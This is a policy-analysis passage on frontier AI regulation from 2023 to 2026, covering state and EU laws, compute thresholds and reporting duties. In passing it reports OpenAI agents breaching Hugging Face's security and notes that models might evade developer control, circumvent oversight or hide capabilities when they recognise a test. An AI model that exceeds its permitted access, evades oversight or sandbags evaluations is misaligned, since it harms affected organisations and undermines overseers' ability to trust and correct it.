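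The EU was further along, having begun work on an AI Act before the letters of 2023. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 based its rules on what a system was for, such as sorting job applications. These rules were a poor fit for general-purpose models, which have no single use. National governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the Act in December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT. They had been discussing it for about a year, so neither ChatGPT nor the letters can have been the original reason.

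The warnings are easier to see in the final text. France, Germany and Italy wanted only codes of conduct for such models, partly to protect young European companies. The compromise of December 2023 instead placed binding duties on the most capable models, which it classed as models with systemic risk. The preamble mentions models that copy themselves and the difficulty of keeping a model aligned with human intent, both familiar concerns in the literature on loss of control.

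### SB 1047 and its veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of computing to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, opens with the "right to warn" letter and later quotes the pause letter and the extinction statement. One of the bill's official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

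The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises what the final version would have required. Before training began, a developer needed security measures, a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a weapon or a cyberattack. It also had to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check whether a customer meant to train such a model. The bill also set a risk limit by prohibiting the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

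If a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth", according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, CalMatters (2024) reported, and eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Opponents feared the cost to start-ups and thought liability would deter companies from releasing model weights, since a developer cannot control what other people do with them. The committee answered that the duty to shut a model down covered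 only copies under the developer's control.

OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI safety instead of the states. Senator Wiener agreed, and said he probably would not have proposed the bill if Congress had acted. Anthropic moved to cautious support after Wiener accepted several of its amendments, and wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs" (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*). Other late changes removed a planned Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen developers day to day, but kept a supervisory board.

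Both houses passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also said it was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He added that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

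The first reason is an argument for a broader law. A year later Newsom signed a bill with the same computing threshold plus a revenue test, so the threshold was probably not the deciding factor in his veto of SB 1047. San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes much of the bill, but not its ban on releasing dangerous models.

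### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended disclosure by companies, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation. The experts pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) mentions two of the difficulties they expected: defining a reportable event clearly, and giving the government enough staff and money to monitor the reports.

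Senator Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, on these recommendations. It contained no ban on release, and it lost several other provisions in the last weeks of the 2025 session:

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
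| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general could issue regulations | A state department advises the legislature |

The change on theft is hard to defend on safety grounds. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that whoever fully controls a model can train its safeguards away. If a theft is reported only after somebody is hurt, the report comes too late to prevent much. The newspaper could not find out who had asked for each edit. Senator Wiener's office mentioned discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but said it could not answer questions about individual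 changes.

The newspaper also divided the maximum fine of $1 million by 50 victims to get $20,000 a life. That figure is misleading because the fine punishes a company that fails to publish, report or follow its own safety framework, and the law does not stop victims from suing over the harm itself. Still, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the fine.

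Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It told legislators that most leading developers already published safety frameworks and test results, but that competition could tempt them to cut back unless the law held everyone to the same standard. OpenAI lobbied against the bill and wanted California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks instead. Meta started a super PAC, a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums, to oppose AI regulation. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

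### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, and required companies to report incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

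Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with California's wording, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In December legislators accepted the California law as a base but won back some stronger provisions. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and New York will have an oversight office for frontier developers. The agreement dropped the ban on release and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

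Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The law requires annual outside audits, the provision that California had dropped. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without any national standard. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

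The Illinois audits check only whether a company follows its own framework, according to Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill. A company could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous. Most of the duties, including the audits, do not begin until January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. At the 2026 pace of releases, several generations of models will appear before then.

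### Retreat in Washington and Brussels

While the states were legislating, the federal government changed direction. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the duty to report safety tests. A new order three days later made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

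The administration and its allies in Congress also wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. After another attempt failed in the autumn, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome.

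A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order worked mainly as a threat. Senator Wiener called it outrageous for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The threat may have discouraged some states, but Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later in December, and Illinois passed a stricter law the next year.

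In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that combined federal safety duties with a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal floor is a national rule that every company must meet and that states may exceed, whereas a ceiling prevents states from demanding more, even if Congress fails to update the rule.

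Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by November Trahan was reworking a later bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte, her co-author, had not agreed to the changes. The dispute is therefore more about whether states may keep regulating frontier models than about whether Congress should regulate them.

The EU also retreated, but on different rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, because technical standards were late and companies had complained about the burden. The EU then moved the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

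### OpenAI's reversal and the elections of 2026

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July.

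OpenAI had already begun to pay for monitoring, which is expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company on the "great cost and delays to frontier research" caused by its new safeguards. Darren Kimura, an executive interviewed for the article, said smaller competitors might struggle to absorb such costs. OpenAI may have wanted both to prevent another incident and to make its rivals pay for the same precautions, but the proposal could be good whatever the company's motives.

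OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal regulation. Anthropic backed a rival network, Public First, which Carson co-founded and which supports stricter rules. Public First spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's win rate was higher partly because many of its candidates ran in safe seats.

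Scott Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. Alex Bores, who helped write the RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in New York in June, even though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But one cryptocurrency fund accounted for about two-thirds of that $250 million, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

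The Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres shaped several key races. Voters who resent higher electricity bills may not support rules about loss of control. Still, politicians of both parties now have more reason to fear looking friendly to the AI industry. Bores told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

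### How much the warnings mattered

Legislators would probably have passed some AI laws in response to ChatGPT even without the expert warnings. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed over a dozen bills on known risks of AI. But without the warnings, it is harder to explain why the frontier laws cover the risks they do. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", though no accident of that kind had hurt anyone when the legislature adopted the definition.

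OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, two weeks after Pritzker signed the last of the three state laws, so the attack cannot have caused them. Other events may have helped the Illinois bill pass. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired, an attack on a water utility that used AI, and an Anthropic model that the company had judged too dangerous to release to the public.

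The warnings had much less influence on how strict the laws were. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, which failed, while more of the industry backed, or at least grudgingly accepted, the bills that became law. Legislators adopted the signatories' account of the danger, but none of the three states ended up with the power the 2024 signatories had asked for, to stop a release.

### Objections to regulating at all

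Meta complained that SB 1047 would "stifle AI development in California". Responding to OpenAI's opposition, Senator Wiener rejected a related claim, that the bill would drive businesses out of the state. According to CalMatters, he said that people had made similar predictions when California adopted privacy and net neutrality laws in 2018, and that these had not come true. Direct figures on the cost of complying with frontier AI laws are scarce. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance and verification under the EU's rules on high-risk systems would together cost €9,000 to €14,500 for a system worth about €170,000, or roughly 5 to 9%. This was a forecast by the body proposing the law, and it concerned much smaller products than frontier models.

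California's law has applied since January 2026, and AI development sped up during the year. The law is therefore unlikely to have slowed innovation much, though nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved without it. The evidence also covers only a duty to disclose, which mostly formalised what the leading companies already did. OpenAI's experience suggests that compulsory monitoring or containment would slow development far more. Legislators who want such rules should argue that they are worth the delay rather than promise that there will be none.

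Another objection is that large companies will use regulation to keep out small ones. The state laws reduce this risk by placing the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Business groups then made the opposite complaint about SB 53, that it largely spared small developers even though the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build a powerful model. Both complaints have some force, but fully answering one makes the other worse. The bargaining over SB 53 also suggests another form of capture, in which companies use their influence to weaken a rule before it passes.

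Companies have also complained about a patchwork of state rules. The rules for frontier models are fairly uniform, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, including the computing threshold. A company that can meet the shortest reporting deadline can meet all of them. OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in April 2026 that the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel". State lawmakers estimate that the three have about 40% of the US AI market, according to WTOP News. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for other AI laws, such as those on hiring or chatbots, which vary much more between states.

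The last common argument is that regulation will help China overtake the United States. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A state attorney general would, however, find it hard to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou. China has also required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, though largely to control what they say about politics. A country could well lose its lead by halting development alone for a long time, but not by requiring developers to report accidents within 72 hours. Some rules may help protect that lead, because a foreign government can quickly steal model weights from a developer with poor security.

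## Which models and developers the rules cover

Frontier AI laws set tests that a developer can apply to itself, rather than naming companies or products. The main tests are how much computation went into training a model and, in several laws, how big the company is.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it chooses before training begins. For a typical language model, the estimate is

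C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words in the training data. The 6 is an approximation. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations.

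Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but is well below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law. A model with 500 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both thresholds. Some real models fall between them. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.

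The formula applies to models that use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N should count only the active ones. If the 200-billion-parameter model activated a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total compute would fall to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. One of their examples assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. With 100,000 such chips, a company could train the 2.4 × 10²⁵-operation model in under six days and the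 1.5 × 10²⁶-operation model in about five weeks.

The Commission asks providers, the Act's term for companies that put a model on the EU market, for estimates accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was just over 10²⁵.

### What goes into the total

Under the EU guidelines, a provider should count all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. In distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the computation used to train the larger model does not count either.

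California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so a developer might report a higher total to the EU than to California for the same model.

The rules cover a model only if it is general as well as trained with enough computation. California's law applies to models that learn from broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The rules don't cover a program that only forecasts the weather or plays chess, however much computation it used.

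This leaves a gap for specialised models that could be dangerous in one field, one of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a US Senate bill, would have partly closed the gap by covering models above 10²⁶ operations that were either general or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work. But few specialised models would have qualified, because they rarely need that much computation.

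### Revenue and spending

In California, anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and has some duties. "Large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have more duties. The $500 million includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a big technology group counts as large.

Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are, though it is a reasonable guide to what the company can afford. A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors could train one of the most capable models in the world and sell nothing, and it would be a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer. The classification also lags behind revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2026 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2027.

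The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives in July, adds a spending test. A developer would be large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the bill would cover a company with small sales and a huge training budget, but not a start-up with no sales.

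### Designation and objections in the EU

The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include test results and the number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

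A provider above the threshold can object when it notifies the Commission, but it must present evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that it is absent. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the objection, though the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

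A model is compared with the best models available at the time, and the Commission expects that level to rise. The provider of an average model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations might well win its case in late 2026, although the same model would have been near the frontier in 2023.

One argument for a fixed standard is that a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does not become harmless when a better model appears. However, the European Commission mentions in an explanatory note that society may adapt to more advanced models, and an older model does become less dangerous if defences improve. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where companies can patch the flaws that a model finds. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute.

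### Modified models

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, that means more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

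Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Few companies will therefore reach the one-third threshold, as the Commission admits. This spares thousands of businesses that make harmless adaptations. But removing a model's safeguards also takes little computation, so somebody could make a downloadable model much more dangerous without becoming responsible for it under these rules. The original provider remains responsible for assessing the risk, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

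California's definition appears to have a similar effect. It covers developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computation to cross the threshold, so it would not cover a company that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model.

### The thresholds in late 2026

A presidential decree sets the threshold for South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act of 2025 originally included a minimum training cost of $100 million and a clause on distilled models. The legislature replaced both with California's wording in March 2026, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank.

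| Law or bill | Training compute | Other tests | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Designation by the Commission | None to the threshold by 27 July |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for a large developer | None, but first review due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | As in California | Cost minimum and distillation clause removed |
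| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | As in California | Signed in July |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | Details left to decree | In force from January |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Introduced in July |

The EU came closer to changing its compute threshold than the table suggests. In February, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and national governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated law of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*) and requires the Commission to amend it when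 necessary to reflect the state of the art.

### Why legislators chose compute

A developer must reserve chips and plan its data before a large training run, so it can know in advance whether the model will cross a compute threshold. The EU relies on this when it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training has not finished. A test based on sales or accidents would not give regulators this early warning.

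Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, and both tend to make a model more capable. It takes little work to estimate, and outsiders can roughly check it if they know how many chips a company has and how long it used them. No other available measure does all of this, so the rules still use compute even though the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy".

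### How the proxy fails

The most basic problem is that training methods improve, so the same ability takes less computation each year. If the amount needed halved annually, an ability that first appeared in a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be reproduced in a model below California's threshold after one year and below the EU's after four. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

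Distillation can produce capable models with much less training compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compared a distilled model of 8 billion parameters with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the distilled model scored 86% and Qwen3-235B scored 85.7%, although Qwen3-235B reportedly took nearly 60,000 times more compute to train.

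The ratio of 60,000 is misleading as a guide to the law because it can only refer to the final distillation step. The small model started from a base model that Alibaba had already trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which by the formula took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-235B activates about 22 billion parameters per token and was trained on a similar amount of data, so it took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly three times as much. One mathematics test is also weak evidence of whether a small model matches a large one at other tasks, such as planning a cyberattack. Still, distillation clearly lets developers get more ability out of each operation that the law counts, and New York has dropped the clause that dealt with it.

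Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation when it answers, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a way into a computer system on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, even though its training compute has not changed. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that they all apply only to training.

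These failures mostly leave dangerous models outside the rules. The thresholds can also cover models that pose little risk, because ordinary companies will eventually be able to afford what only a few could before.

### How many models are above each threshold

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens more were likely to pass that level within months. The Commission had noted that only a handful of companies developed such models.

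When Biden's 2023 order adopted the 10²⁶ threshold, no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation says Grok 3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first to do so. It also cites Epoch AI's projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the counts for both thresholds are estimates, and any precise total for late 2026 would be a guess.

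The Center for Data Innovation objects that a rule meant for a handful of systems will end up covering about 200. Whether that is too many depends on how many of them are dangerous. If most are routine business tools, the paperwork will cost developers money and distract regulators from the few dangerous ones.

The same argument arose in October 2026 over a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which would set the threshold at 10²⁵. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right that the bill would cover more companies over time if the threshold never changes. How much that would hurt start-ups depends on whether the bill exempts small companies from its more expensive duties.

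### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of the thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Beyond Training* describes researchers who find compute a practical tool for regulation but want it combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. On this view, compute should only identify which models need closer review. Flagging a harmless model does little damage if the review is inexpensive and the model can then be exempted from the rules.

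The EU's rules fit this defence fairly well, because the Commission can add a model that the threshold misses and exempt one that it wrongly catches. California's rules do not, because no official there can designate a dangerous model below 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer above that threshold cannot argue for an exemption. The California legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to act again.

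### Coverage by capability

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model depends on computation, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office confirms. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill would cover models according to what they can do, but capabilities matter only later, when developers assess their models and when officials decide whether to use emergency powers.

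The bill also lets a Commerce Department official raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The official would review the threshold at least every two years and take account of better algorithms. But better algorithms make dangerous abilities possible with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The official could exempt harmless models by raising it, but only Congress could extend the rules to dangerous models below it.

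Another bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer to covering models based on what they can do. It would require an official to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could threaten national security or public safety, and then designate the models and developers that the law covers. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give a similar task to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

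Such a definition would measure something much closer to the danger, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. If only covered developers had to run the tests, a company could stay outside the law by not testing its models. A compute threshold can solve this problem by determining which developers must test, and the results can then determine which further duties apply. Even then, the results would be less reliable if models recognised a test and hid what they can do.

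California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the state's definitions by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, it is to consider whether developers can tell early and easily whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on these criteria and capability tests do badly, so the department may well keep a compute threshold even if it accepts most of the criticism.

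## What developers must report about their models

Developers must report on any model that crosses a compute threshold, even if nothing goes wrong. These routine reports mostly draw on the developer's own tests and plans, but who can read them depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, a regulator receives a detailed confidential report on each model. In California, companies publish a shorter report and send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

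### The first mandatory scheme

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first duty for developers to report on their models. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets a president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can supply the country's defence.

Companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planned to, had to describe their training runs and report who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any tests that dealt with biological weapons, software flaws, influence over events or the model's ability to copy itself.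 The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was only 10²³ FLOP, so the rules covered some specialised models that later laws left out.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Officials could use this to check the other reports. A cluster at the order's minimum of 10²⁰ operations a second, running at half speed, takes about 23 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If its owner had reported no training, an official could ask what the cluster had been used for.

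The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first collected information from companies through a compulsory survey sent on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, so that the bureau would not lose track of it between two large training runs.

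The Bureau planned to use the reports mainly for defence. It wanted to know whether models were reliable and secure enough to build into military equipment, whether the government should encourage companies to develop more of them, and whether an adversary could use them to make weapons. It would have kept everything confidential.

The reporting rule was still a draft in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind it two months later, before regular reporting had begun. Because the survey answers were confidential, outsiders can't judge whether they were useful. A reporting duty that rests on an executive order is weak because the next president can end it in a day. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models expands government review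 of them but keeps it voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Notification and Model Reports in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that knows its model will use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training must notify the European Commission and include the evidence, even if training has not started. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks and keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request, but the Act does not specify what a risk report should contain.

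Providers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, can rely on it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and later a Model Report on each model. The Model Report is due by the day the company releases the model in the EU. If the company has sent an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 working days later. The report describes the model, how the company intends it to behave, the risks the company looked for and the safeguards it chose. It also includes random samples of what testers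 asked and how the model responded, so that an official can check the quality of the tests.

The company must also justify its decision to go ahead by explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what margin for error it has left and what would invalidate its reasoning. Suppose tests show that a model cannot guide a novice through one difficult step in growing a virus. The company would have to argue that this failure makes the overall risk acceptable. It might add that the argument no longer holds if users can connect the model to specialised biology software. An official who disagrees can then identify the weak point in the argument and ask for more evidence. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

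Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public sees little of them. Confidentiality lets companies be frank about a model's weak points, but the AI Office then gets no help from outside scientists who might notice a badly designed test.

### California's frameworks, transparency reports and summaries

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and handles the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. The law does not prescribe what the company's policy on each topic must be. For example, the framework must address the use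 of third parties to assess risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that this requires the company to describe its own policy, not to hire an auditor.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Only large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A well-funded start-up with no sales could therefore release a frontier model without reporting on its catastrophic risks.

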